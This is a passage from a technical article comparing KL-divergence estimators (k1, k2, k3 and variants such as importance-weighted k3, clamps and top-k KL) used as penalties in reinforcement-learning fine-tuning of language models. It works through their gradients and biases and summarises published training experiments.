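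With reused samples, k1 as a loss can do active harm. The average of log π_θ over samples from the old policy is

E_old[log π_θ] = E_old[log π_old] − KL(π_old, π_θ)

The first term on the right is fixed, so minimising the loss increases the KL between the old policy, which generated the samples, and the current one. The update moves the policy in no particular direction relative to the reference.

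k2 also fails when it is moved from the loss to the reward, because its value then becomes the coefficient. For the rare token, that coefficient is +66.3, which pushes the token's probability down when it should go up.

### The three estimators side by side

The figures for the rare token refer to the two-token example, where r is 100,000.

| Property | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a single value | Either | Never negative | Never negative |
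| Bias as an estimate of reverse KL | None | Too high or too low | None, if the policy can produce everything the reference can |
| Relative noise when the models are close | High | Low | Low |
| Standard deviation in the two-token example | 0.012 | 0.066 | 100 |
| Growth in size as r increases | log r | ½ (log r)² | r |
| Coefficient as a loss | 1 | −log r | 1 − r |
| Coefficient for the rare token | 1 | −11.5 | −99,999 |
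| Average gradient as a loss | Zero | Reverse KL | Forward KL |

### k2 as a measure of drift

The direction of k2's bias follows from the formula for its average, ½ Var(log r) + ½ (reverse KL)². Subtracting the reverse KL shows that k2 is too high exactly when

Var(log r) > KL × (2 − KL)

where KL means the reverse KL. The two sides are 1 and 0.75 in Schulman's second test, and 0.13 and 0.35 in the three-token example. Once the reverse KL exceeds 2, the right side is negative and k2 always overestimates.

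k2 also stops being convex in r once r passes e, so its average is not a true f-divergence. Convexity matters because it guarantees that an f-divergence never increases as the policy moves in a straight line towards the reference. k2's average has no such guarantee. In the two-token example, with the reference still at 0.1, it behaves like this:

| Policy's probability of the rare token | r | True reverse KL | Average of k2 |
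|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.016 |
| 0.000001 | 100,000 | 0.105 | 0.006 |

From the second row on, k2's average falls even though the policy keeps drifting away from the reference. An engineer watching a chart of k2 could think the policy was moving back toward the reference. The gradient is unaffected, because training with k2 as a loss does not follow the gradient of k2's average, but the chart needs a different estimator.

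The training library verl has an option that separates the two jobs. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* gives its formula, under the name k3+:

k3+ = k2 − detach(k2) + detach(k3)

The first two terms cancel in value, so the reported value is k3. Only the first term has a gradient, so the update uses the gradient of k2. The reported value can still spike on a rare sample, but the spike no longer affects the update.

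### A different target for training

Replacing k3 with k2 also changes the penalty from forward KL to reverse KL. On the logit of token j, the two gradients are

forward KL: π_θ(j) − π_ref(j)

reverse KL: π_θ(j) × (log(π_θ(j)/π_ref(j)) − KL(π_θ, π_ref))

As the policy drops a token, the forward gradient approaches −π_ref(j), but the reverse gradient shrinks to zero because of the factor in front. This is why the gradients for the rare token are −0.1 and about −0.00001. If a trainer could follow each average gradient exactly with a learning rate of 1, raising the rare token's log-odds by 1 would take about 5 updates under forward KL and about 28,000 under reverse KL. k2 therefore does almost nothing to restore behavior that is common in the reference but that the policy has dropped.

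k2 doesn't estimate this tiny gradient precisely either. The standard deviation of its estimate on the rare logit is about 0.01, roughly a thousand times the average, and k3 has the same relative noise. k2 is safer because its spikes are small enough not to overwhelm the rest of the batch.

Once there is a reward, the two penalties lead to the two best policies given earlier. Both follow from setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(y) to a constant, since the probabilities must sum to one. For reverse KL this gives

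R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = constant, so π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

and for forward KL

R(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = c, so π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(c − R(y))

Take two options with π_ref = (0.5, 0.5), rewards R = (1, 0) and β = 0.5. Under reverse KL, the weights are in the ratio exp(2) to 1, so the first option gets 7.389/8.389 = 0.881. Under forward KL, the probabilities sum to one when

0.25/(c − 1) + 0.25/c = 1, or c² − 1.5c + 0.25 = 0

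The root above 1 is c = 1.309, and the first option gets 0.25/0.309 = 0.809.

That gap is modest, but it widens quickly as β falls. At *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the less rewarded option fares as follows:

| Penalty | β | Probability of the second option | Its ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.5 | 0.119 | 4.2 |
| Forward KL | 0.5 | 0.191 | 2.6 |
| Reverse KL | 0.04 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |
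| Forward KL | 0.04 | 0.020 | 25.5 |

At the forward KL optimum, r equals (c − R)/β, and no ratio can exceed 1 plus the range of the rewards divided by β, which is 26 here. The reverse KL optimum allows ratios that grow exponentially in 1/β. So k2 removes the exploding coefficient, but its target policy has far more extreme ratios than k3's. Real runs usually stop well short of either optimum, but k3 will probably become a worse monitor after a switch to k2.

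In their test with 100 options, Tang and Munos found that k2's gradient moved the policy towards the reverse KL optimum. The policy settled some distance from the optimum with 4 samples per update, and got closer with 16 and 64.

Whether the change of target is an improvement depends on what the penalty is for. Tang and Munos call k3's forward KL gradient a bug, while a concurrent analysis discussed it as a design choice. Tang and Munos have a good case when the stated aim is reverse KL, as in GRPO. But a developer who adds the penalty to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills may prefer forward KL, which penalizes the model for dropping anything the reference model does. That developer would need a less volatile estimator of forward KL than k3.

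### What k2 leaves unsolved

k2's coefficient grows slowly, but it has no limit in either direction. The side that matters more in ordinary training is the one where the policy overuses a token, because those are the tokens it samples. Suppose the policy has learned to use a formatting token almost every time, and the reference gives it a probability of 10⁻⁹. k3's coefficient is 1, while k2's is 20.7. At β = 0.04 that is a steady push of 0.83 against the token, about as strong as the push from the reward. Reverse KL requires this, but it means that a β tuned for k3 can be much too strong for k2.

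The coefficient is larger when the log-ratio is taken over a whole output, because the per-token log-ratios add up. A gap of 0.02 per token over 20,000 tokens gives a log-ratio of 400, and k2 multiplies the score function of the entire output by 400. That coefficient is large but finite, whereas exp(400) would overflow even in fp32.

Stale samples still bias the gradient. The next table repeats the earlier case of a token to which the old policy and the reference both gave a probability of 0.1, and adds k2:

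| Policy's probability now | k2: coefficient | k2: share of the average, fresh samples | k2: share, reused samples | k3: share, reused samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | −0.22 | −0.018 | −0.022 | −0.025 |
| 0.01 | −2.3 | −0.023 | −0.23 | −0.9 |
| 0.001 | −4.6 | −0.0046 | −0.46 | −9.9 |
| 0.0001 | −6.9 | −0.0007 | −0.69 | −99.9 |

In the last row, the reused samples make k2's push a thousand times too strong, the same factor as for k3. The absolute error is much smaller than k3's because k2's coefficient is much smaller. Liu and colleagues recommend multiplying the coefficient by the importance weight, with PPO-style clipping, and recomputing it at every update.

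Old samples do not move k2's target if the reward and the penalty have the same weight on each sample and the trainer subtracts the right baseline. At the reverse KL optimum, R − β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the same for every output (0.717 for both options in the example with β = 0.5). Subtracting that constant as the baseline makes every sample's coefficient zero, whichever policy generated it. Tang and Munos cite earlier work showing that a squared log-ratio is the only penalty that preserves the optimal policy in this way. GRPO does not meet the equal-weight condition because it applies the importance weight only to the reward term.

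The remaining gap concerns long outputs. Write ℓ_t for log(π_θ/π_ref) at position t and s_t for the score function there. Tang and Munos split the gradient of reverse KL for whole outputs into two parts:

E_θ[Σ_t s_t Σ_{u≥t} ℓ_u] = E_θ[Σ_t ℓ_t s_t] + E_θ[Σ_t s_t Σ_{u>t} ℓ_u]

k2 applied to each token gives only the first part. The second part covers the effect of each token on the penalties that come after it.

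For example, suppose an output has two tokens, and both models assign probability 0.5 to each of X and Y as the first token. Their next-token distributions are identical after X but have a reverse KL of 1 after Y. The policy could reduce its total KL by producing Y less often, and the full gradient on Y's logit is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The per-token loss gives the first token no gradient, because that token's log-ratio is zero.

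PPO puts k1 in the reward, which includes both parts because the advantage at each token accounts for later rewards. Putting k1 in the reward is therefore not equivalent to using k2 as a loss when the loss is per token. Liu and colleagues avoid the issue by treating the whole output as a single action. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* finds the same omission in every per-token penalty of this kind and notes that importance weights do not restore the missing part.

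Squaring the summed log-ratio of the whole output restores the full KL gradient. The coefficient at each token then includes the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which add variance to the gradient estimate without changing its average. Tang and Munos drop those terms, so the coefficient at position t is the sum of the log-ratios from t onwards.

### Who uses the squared form

The clearest example of k2 in use is REINFORCE++ (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a family of training methods without a value model. The basic method puts k1 in the reward. The variant for harder reasoning tasks samples several outputs per prompt and adds k2 as a separate loss. Hu and colleagues chose k2 for its exact gradient and cite k3's variance and risk of overflow. The variant beat GRPO on mathematics problems that require tools, but it also normalises advantages over the whole batch, so the result does not isolate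 the effect of k2.

Ou and colleagues use k2 with whole-output scores for diffusion language models. These scores are noisy approximations, and the noise distorts k2 much less than k3. In the earlier case of two identical models and an error with a standard deviation of 3, k3 averages about 89, while k2 averages 3²/2 = 4.5. Some distortion remains, because minimising k2 also rewards the model for making the approximation less noisy.

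Liu and colleagues count ProRL among the users of k2, but a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), gives it the same gradient coefficient as GRPO. That coefficient contains the ratio r and so belongs to k3. There is some reason to trust Liu and colleagues on this, because Jason Klein Liu co-wrote REINFORCE++ with Jian Hu, an author of ProRL. The shared authorship also means that these projects are not independent evidence in favor of k2.

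The log-ratio in the Kimi K1.5 objective has a different purpose. It compares the policy with a recent copy of itself, which limits how far the policy moves in each round but does not tie it to a fixed reference. This is true whether or not the log-ratio is squared.

Recent advice favours k2's gradient more often than k2 itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports the recommendation to use k2, although it prints k3 with the ratio inverted. *What Broke & Why* says using k2 as a loss is the principled choice, but recommends putting k1 in the reward until libraries provide a k3 with importance weights. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes a method that also uses plain log-ratios, which it sums over the rest of the output and adds after GRPO has normalised the rewards.

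## Other repairs and what each costs

Using k2 as the loss removes the exploding gradient, but k2 is a poor measure of KL and still gives old samples the wrong weight. Other repairs keep k3 and change its weight, gradient or range, and some use more than the sampled token.

### Multiplying k3 by the importance weight

GRPO applies the importance weight ρ = π_θ/π_old to the reward but not to the penalty. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identified this omission, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects it by multiplying k3 by ρ at each token:

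ρ k3 = ρr − ρ − ρ log r

The weight cancels the denominator that makes r explode:

ρr = (π_θ/π_old) × (π_ref/π_θ) = π_ref/π_old

The current policy no longer appears in this term, so its gradient is zero. Since ∇ρ = ρs, where s is the score function, the other two terms give

∇(ρ k3) = −ρs + ρs + ρ log(π_θ/π_ref) s = ρ log(π_θ/π_ref) s

This is k2's gradient multiplied by the importance weight. The next table returns to the token to which the old policy and the reference both gave a probability of 0.1:

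| Policy's probability now | ρ | Coefficient of plain k3 | Coefficient of weighted k3 | Weighted k3's share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.8 | −0.25 | −0.18 | −0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −9 | −0.23 | −0.023 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | −99 | −0.046 | −0.0046 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | −999 | −0.0069 | −0.0007 |

The last column matches what k2 gives on fresh samples, so the bias from old samples is gone. The coefficient can never fall below −0.37 × π_ref/π_old, because x log x is never less than −1/e. For this token, that limit is −0.37.

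The gradient has to flow through ρ. Programmers often detach importance weights, and a detached ρ would give the coefficient

ρ(1 − r) = ρ − π_ref/π_old

This averages to the gradient of forward KL. It also doesn't help with a rare token in a fresh sample, where ρ is 1 and the coefficient is still −99,999. If the weight is also differentiated, the coefficient is −11.5.

Even then, the software reaches −11.5 by adding two huge numbers, +99,987.5 from the weight and −99,999 from k3. In fp32, neighbouring numbers of that size are 0.008 apart, so little is lost. In bf16 they are 512 apart, and the answer disappears in the rounding. A trainer can avoid the problem by doing the cancellation on paper first:

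```
rho       = exp(logp - old_logp)
log_ratio = logp - ref_logp
k3        = exp(-log_ratio) - 1 + log_ratio

loss = rho * k3                          # DeepSeek-V3.2
loss = detach(rho * log_ratio) * logp    # same gradient, nothing to cancel
```

The main drawback is that ρ has no upper limit. Suppose the old policy sampled a token with probability 0.000001, the reference gives that token 0.1, and earlier updates on the batch have raised the policy's probability to 0.001. Then ρ is 1,000 and the weighted coefficient is 1,000 × log 0.01, or about −4,600, whereas plain k3 would give −99. The weight prevents very large coefficients for tokens whose probability has fallen since sampling, but can create them for tokens whose probability has risen. PPO's clipping does not prevent this, because DeepSeek keeps the penalty outside the clipped term.

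DeepSeek reports that the correction helps training converge stably. The same recipe contains three other changes aimed at old or mismatched samples, so the report does not show how much the correction contributes. Truncated sampling breaks importance weighting, so in one of these changes DeepSeek saves the list of permitted tokens at each position and applies it to the current policy as well.

A per-token weight corrects for the difference between the old and current policies on that token, but not on the text before it. Even if the current policy would rarely have written the first half of an output, the penalties in the second half still count in full. An exact correction multiplies the weights of all the tokens so far. Amini and colleagues use a whole-output weight of this kind when they extend their own estimator to old samples. But these products compound over long outputs just as whole-output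 ratios do, so a few outputs can dominate the batch. Per-token weights avoid this but introduce some bias.

### Regularized Policy Gradient

Zhang, Liu and colleagues build the weighted penalty into a method called Regularized Policy Gradient. The method penalises drift from the old policy, so π_ref = π_old and the penalty's coefficient becomes ρ log ρ. As a token's probability falls towards zero, this coefficient falls to −0.37 and then returns to zero. As the probability rises above its old value, the coefficient grows, reaching 23 at ρ = 10.

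To control that growth, Zhang and colleagues put the penalty inside the clipping. They subtract β log ρ from the advantage, then multiply the result by a clipped ρ. Ordinary PPO clipping would not be enough because, when the advantage is negative and ρ is large, PPO uses the unclipped term and the loss grows without limit, as *KLip-PPO* (2026) illustrates. Regularized Policy Gradient adds a second bound for that case. Clipping introduces bias because the clipped weight is no longer the correct one, and the paper lists the choice of clipping range as an open problem.

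Using the old policy as the reference also saves memory, because the trainer can store the old policy's log-probabilities with the samples and keep only one model in GPU memory during the update. However, the method replaces its reference periodically, or when the measured KL passes a target, so it limits how quickly the policy moves but not how far it can eventually get from its starting point.

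In the paper's runs with outputs of up to 8,000 tokens, four versions of the method scored between 47% and 53% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, after 400 steps. GRPO scored 34%, and DAPO, which has no KL penalty, scored 45%. DAPO is the fairer comparison because the new method uses DAPO's clipping range and prompt selection method. On AIME 2024, one of the two reverse KL versions scored 45%, below DAPO's 54%. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of importance-weighting the penalty.

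### Reporting one estimate and differentiating another

The k3+ option in verl reports k3's value but uses k2's gradient. If k3 overflows to infinity, the reported loss is infinite, but the gradient stays finite because the software never differentiates the detached k3.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, reach the same combination by another route. They multiply k3 by π_θ/detach(π_θ), a fraction that always equals 1 but whose gradient is the score function:

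∇(k3 × π_θ/detach(π_θ)) = k3 s + (1 − r) s = −log r × s

One repair uses k3 both in the reward and as a loss, so that the errors of the two cancel. It has the same rounding problem as DeepSeek's version. k3+ avoids this problem.

Their second estimator, K4, multiplies a detached k1 by the same fraction. Its gradient is again that of k2, but its value is k1, so it measures drift with the same strengths and weaknesses as k1.

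All three combinations share k2's bias on old samples, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also notes. Multiplying any of them by a detached ρ restores the correct average at each token and gives the same gradient as DeepSeek's formula, but it also adds the noise in ρ.

Zhang and Ba also construct K5, for trainers who want forward KL. Its value is r log r and its coefficient is 1 − r. The value and the gradient now estimate the same divergence, but for the rare token the coefficient is still −99,999, the same as k3's, and the value is about 1.15 million.

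### Clamps

A clamp is easy to add to k3, and it prevents overflow if the code clamps the log-ratio before exponentiating it. But the clamp's gradient is zero outside the chosen range. *KLip-PPO* describes the same effect for the clipped importance weight in PPO.

Suppose a trainer caps k3 at 10. The cap takes effect when

r − 1 − log r = 10, or r ≈ 13.6

For a token to which the reference gives a probability of 0.1, the penalty pulls harder and harder as the policy's probability falls to 0.0073. Below that it stops pulling altogether. The next table compares this cap with some limits on log r, again for a reference probability of 0.1:

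| Limit | Strongest coefficient | Policy's probability below which the penalty stops |
|---|---|---|
| log r at most 20 | −490 million | 0.0000000002 |
| log r at most 10 | −22,000 | 0.0000045 |
| log r at most 5 | −147 | 0.0007 |
| k3 at most 10 | −12.6 | 0.0073 |

A loose clamp does little beyond preventing overflow. A tight clamp removes the explosion but also removes nearly all of the penalty on dropped tokens. In the two-token example, capping k3 at 10 shrinks the average gradient on the rare token's logit from −0.1 to −0.0000001, because almost all of that gradient came from samples where the cap makes it zero. The cap also lowers the average of k3 from 0.105 to 0.0054, so a chart of the capped value would show very little drift.

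The same cap also applies to tokens that the policy overuses, once r falls below about 0.00002. The formatting token from the previous section, to which the reference gives a probability of 10⁻⁹, has a k3 of 19.7, so the penalty would have no effect on it in any output.

Combining a cap with DeepSeek's weight is worse than using either alone. Once k3 reaches the cap, the loss is 10ρ and its gradient is 10ρs. For a rare token in a fresh sample, the coefficient of s changes from −11.5 to +10, so the penalty lowers the token's probability when it should raise it. Zhang and Ba's weighted k3 would fail in the same way.

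A better place for the clamp is the coefficient:

```
loss = detach(clamp(log_ratio, -c, c)) * logp
```

With c = 5, the rare token's coefficient stays at −5 however much rarer the token becomes. This is the gradient of the Huber loss, which is k2 with its quadratic tails replaced by linear ones. The average gradient is no longer exactly the reverse KL gradient, but the penalty's gradient never falls to zero on rare tokens.

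Whether a trainer encounters this problem depends on the library. Jung observes that many implementations clamp the log-ratio, but not all do. The documentation for *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a function in PyTorch's TorchRL library, gives the plain formula exp(d) − 1 − d, where d is log r, and mentions no clamp. TorchRL's GRPO loss uses the same approximation. The documentation also warns that if the tokens come from any source other than the scored policy, the average "no longer estimates either KL divergence". This warning applies to every stale sample, and the function has no argument for an importance weight.

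### A coefficient that cannot exceed 1

Clamps are unnecessary if the coefficient has a natural limit. One way to get this is to use the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio:

loss = detach(π_θ − π_ref) × log π_θ

The coefficient always lies between −1 and 1. Averaged over fresh samples, the gradient is

Σ_y π_θ(y) (π_θ(y) − π_ref(y)) ∇log π_θ(y) = ∇ ½ Σ_y (π_θ(y) − π_ref(y))²

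This loss penalises the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities, which differs from KL in either direction. It has little effect on unlikely tokens. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the policy raises it to 0.01, the coefficient is 0.0099, while k2's is 4.6. In the two-token example, the average gradient on the rare token's logit is about 60 times weaker than reverse KL's, which is already very weak.

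The penalty also has to work token by token. A 500-token output whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, so the coefficient for a whole output would be practically zero.

Here are the coefficients for two tokens to which the reference gives a probability of 0.1. The policy gave the first a probability of 0.000001 when it was sampled and still does. It gave the second a probability of 0.1 when it was sampled and now gives it 0.0001.

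| Penalty | Rare token, fresh sample | Token from an old sample |
|---|---|---|
| k3 | −99,999 | −999 |
| k3 times ρ, gradient through ρ | −11.5 | −0.0069 |
| k3 times ρ, ρ detached | −99,999 | −0.999 |
| Value of k3, gradient of k2 | −11.5 | −6.9 |
| k3 with a cap of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference of probabilities | −0.1 | −0.1 |

### Using the whole next-token distribution

Every penalty so far responds to a dropped token only when the policy samples it. But the policy and the reference both compute a probability for every token at every position, so a trainer can use those probabilities without waiting for the token to be sampled.

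The estimator of Amini and colleagues adds up the exact next-token KL along each sampled output, as the first section described. They derive it by Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard technique that replaces a noisy quantity with its average given part of the sample. Here the known part is the text so far. The variance of any estimate splits into two pieces:

Var(estimate) = Var(E[estimate | text so far]) + E[Var(estimate | text so far)]

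Averaging over the next token removes the second piece, so the variance cannot increase. The estimate is still unbiased, and it is never negative because each term is a true KL. In the two-token example, it is 0.105 whichever token the policy draws.

In a test on film reviews, this method's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for k1. Their variance is roughly half of k1's, so the trainer needs about half as many outputs for the same accuracy. The remaining noise comes from the text before each position, which this method still samples.

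Amini and colleagues also give the matching gradient for whole outputs, which includes the effect of each token on later penalties that a per-token loss leaves out. They prove that its mean squared error is never larger than that of the usual gradient based on k1. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 five times with each gradient, the results varied widely between runs with the usual gradient but not with the new one. They then trained 18 models with each gradient over a range of β. The new gradient produced 76% of the models with the best available trade-off between reward and KL. This shows a benefit over the noisier k1 gradient, but the experiment did not include k3 as a loss.

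They say the estimator was absent from earlier literature, but *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) had already used it to measure drift. That study sampled one response to each of 256 prompts and summed the exact next-token KL along each response. For its largest model, it used only 32 prompts to save computation.

Amini and colleagues find that the extra sum does not change how the running time scales, because generating a token already requires a score for every token in the vocabulary. Memory is a bigger problem. Storing the distributions takes 210 gigabytes per model in the earlier example with about a million positions. A trainer can avoid this by processing a few outputs at a time and discarding their distributions, but then the reference model has to run alongside the policy.

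### Exact for the likely tokens, sampled for the rest

Most of the probability at each position belongs to a few tokens, which suggests a compromise. Zhang and Ba's top-k KL computes the sum exactly for the k most likely tokens and samples one token z to represent all the others. For reverse KL, with Q for the set of likely tokens and T for the total probability that the policy gives to the rest, the estimate is

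Σ_{j in Q} π_θ(j) log(π_θ(j)/π_ref(j)) + T log(π_θ(z)/π_ref(z))

The trainer draws z separately from the token the policy generated. In the two-token example with k = 1, Q holds the common token, so z is always the rare one. The rare token therefore enters every estimate with a weight of 0.000001, instead of one estimate in a million at full weight, and the estimate is exact. Zhang and Ba also tried reusing the generated token when it fell outside Q. This saves the extra draw, but they prove it has higher variance.

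With k = 32, the million positions need about 34 million stored probabilities per model, or 67 megabytes at two bytes each, plus a record of which tokens they belong to. The forward pass still computes all the scores, but the trainer can then discard most of them.

Differentiating this formula directly gives a biased gradient, because the exact part contributes an extra term, Σ_{j in Q} ∇π_θ(j). This sum would be zero over the whole vocabulary, since the probabilities always add up to one, but it is not zero over Q alone. If the extra term is left in place, it pushes probability from the likely tokens to the unlikely ones. Zhang and Ba subtract a correction whose value is zero and whose gradient cancels the extra term. The estimate and its gradient are then unbiased for any k.

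The top-k method also has a version for forward KL, in which Q holds the reference's most likely tokens and z is sampled from the reference. It suits developers who want a model to keep its earlier behaviour. In the two-token example, k3's gradient averages −0.1 but comes in rare bursts of −99,999, while the top-k version gives −0.1 on every sample.

The forward version has an instability of its own, though. Working through its formula, the coefficient on z is

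T_ref × (π_θ(z)/π_ref(z) − 1)

where T_ref is the reference's total probability outside Q. The ratio is now the other way up, so it explodes when the policy strongly favours a token that the reference almost never uses. If T_ref is 0.01 and the token has a probability of 0.5 under the policy and 10⁻⁹ under the reference, the coefficient is 5 million in one draw out of 10 million. The large term comes from a baseline that averages to zero together with the correction. Removing both leaves a coefficient of −T_ref, which is unbiased and never larger than 1 in size. Removing the sampled token altogether also works, and costs little accuracy if Q covers nearly all of the reference's probability.

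Zhang and Ba tested the method by training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. They also replaced the frozen reference with a moving average of the policy's own parameters. The average scores over seven sets of questions were:

| Penalty | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| k3 | Frozen | 31.2% |
| k3 | Moving average | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse KL | Moving average | 36.4% |
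| Top-k reverse KL, extra term left in | Moving average | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward KL | Moving average | 42.3% |
| Top-k forward KL, no sampled token | Moving average | 42.2% |

The most informative comparison is between k3 and top-k forward KL with the same moving reference. Both have a forward KL gradient on average, at least on fresh samples, so most of the 7.5-point gain probably comes from the steadier and more detailed signal. The reverse KL results are harder to interpret. Reverse KL did well only with the extra term that the correction is designed to remove, which suggests that the model benefited from spreading its probability more widely.

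An exact sum does not use the sampled token at a position, so it needs no importance weight for that token, although the text before it still comes from the old policy. Top-k KL with a separately drawn z has the same advantage, as long as the trainer weights z by the distribution that produced it.

Zhang and Ba's penalty also leaves out each token's effect on later penalties, which they argue is better for long reasoning, where the full gradient penalises a token for everything that follows it. In their search experiment, WARP, which penalises whole outputs, scored only 10.6%, but WARP is a complete training method, so the score may reflect more than its penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* treats the same omission as an error to correct. The disagreement is more about what the penalty should do than about how to estimate it.

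### k3 as a threshold

k3 is harmless if nobody differentiates it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, use it only to decide when to clip an update. They compare the policy with the old policy and compute

ρ − 1 − log ρ

This is k3 for samples from the old policy, which is correctly in the denominator because it generated them. If the result is at most 0.07, the token contributes its usual gradient from the reward. Above 0.07, the token contributes nothing if the update would move its probability further from the old value. A token whose probability has fallen a millionfold gives 12.8, which is far above the threshold, but the size of the excess has no further effect.

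The rule is equivalent to clipping ρ at 0.671 and 1.422, where the formula equals 0.07. A token's probability can therefore rise by 42% but fall by only 33% before clipping starts. Wu and colleagues argue that allowing larger increases encourages exploration, because the probability of promising but unlikely tokens can grow faster.

Wu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model three times with each of several rules and averaged its accuracy over three mathematics competitions. The k3 rule scored 23.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across runs. A k2 rule with the same threshold scored 22.6%, as did ordinary clipping at its best setting. With only three runs each, these differences are too small to show reliably which rule is best. The k2 rule is also almost the same method as the k3 rule, since it clips ρ at 0.688 and 1.454. By Wu and colleagues' theorem, any advantage of the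 k3 rule comes from its two limits on ρ, which a trainer could set directly. Accuracy dropped sharply when they raised the threshold above 0.07, so it also needs to be chosen carefully.

This rule replaces PPO's clipping, not the KL penalty. It limits each update, but many small updates can still move the policy any distance from the reference. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses both kinds of control. It averages log(π_old/π_θ) over each output. If the average is too high and the output's advantage is negative, it removes that output from the reward part of the loss but keeps the weighted k3 penalty on it.

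## What training experiments found

In most published runs, training with k3 as a loss does not explode. The model failed to learn in one experiment, which used a diffusion language model, and made little progress in another, where the policy started far from the reference.

| Study | Setting | k3 as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mathematics, fresh samples | Trained, but drifted further than k2 |
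| Shah and colleagues | Mathematics, fresh samples | Stable, with lower scores than k1 in the reward |
| Shah and colleagues | Arithmetic puzzles and mathematics, old samples | Stable |
| Tang and Munos | Mathematics, policy close to the reference | About the same as k2's gradient |
| Tang and Munos | Small model copying a large one | Little progress |
| Ou and colleagues | Sudoku, diffusion model, whole-output ratios | Gradient spikes, no learning |
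| Ou and colleagues | Sudoku, diffusion model, per-token ratios | About the same as k2 |

### Comparing k2 and k3 at the same β

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on 7,300 mathematics problems. Each batch had 32 prompts with 8 outputs each, and they made a single update on all 256, so every sample came from the current policy. The reward depended on the format and the final answer. They set β to 0.5, more than ten times the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

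Rewards were lower with either penalty than with none. With k2, the policy's log-probabilities stayed closer to the reference's than with k3, and the rewards and output lengths varied less. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern more strongly. With k3, that model sometimes earned a higher reward in the early and middle parts of training, but its rewards fluctuated more and its outputs were shorter.

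Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that k2 regularises better. But at the same β, k2 is a stronger penalty than k3 on tokens that the policy overuses. GRPO's advantages are usually about 1 in size. At β = 0.5, k2 cancels an advantage of 1 once the policy gives a token e², or about 7.4, times its reference probability. The k3 coefficient on an overused token is always below 1, so its penalty at this β stays below 0.5 and cannot cancel that advantage. The policy should therefore drift further under k3 even if it never samples a rare token.

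The fluctuating rewards are also hard to interpret. If an answer earns 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the variance of the reward is P(1 − P), where P is the success rate. The variance therefore rises from 0.16 at a success rate of 20% to 0.24 at 40%. Some of the extra variance with k3 may come from the model solving more problems.

The benchmark scores do not favour k2. These are averages over six mathematics scores and three tests of general knowledge and reasoning:

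| Training | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 as a loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 as a loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 as a loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

k3 is level with k2 or slightly ahead in every column, and both are far behind training with no penalty. The gaps between k2 and k3 are at most 1.8 points. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, warns that luck alone can put a single run two points or more from the average, and that even three runs do not settle a difference of two or three points.

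Before training, the 7B model scored 18.2% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing among four options would give about 25%. It was probably giving answers that the grader could not read. Much of the gain in general scores from training without a penalty may therefore come from learning to answer in the right format, which a β of 0.5 held back.

A fairer comparison measures the reward reached with each penalty at the same distance from the reference. Tang and Munos did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset and several values of β. They plotted reward against the reverse KL of whole outputs. The curves were similar for k3 as a loss and for a penalty with k2's gradient. Tang and Munos suggest this was because the policy stayed so close to the reference that forward and reverse KL were nearly equal. At every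 β, k1 as a loss had the highest KL for a given reward, as expected, since its average gradient is zero.

### Stable training with k3

Shah and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that training with k3 as a loss can be stable. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with fresh samples and tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used RLOO, which samples several outputs per prompt and uses the average reward of the other outputs as each output's baseline.

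The four arrangements they compared behaved very differently:

- k1 in the reward was stable.
- k3 as a loss was stable.
- k1 as a loss was unstable at some values of β on Qwen, and at every value except 0.1 on Llama.
- k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every β, on both models.

The last result matches the sign error derived earlier.

Of the two stable arrangements, k1 in the reward gave better scores. The in-domain tests were two sets of mathematics problems, and the out-of-domain tests were college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, its average advantage over k3 as a loss was:

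| Model | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These gains are relative, so an improvement of 19.06% would raise a score of 40% to 47.6%, not to 59%. The larger gain is out of domain for Qwen but in domain for Llama, so the results do not show that k1 in the reward is especially good for generalisation.

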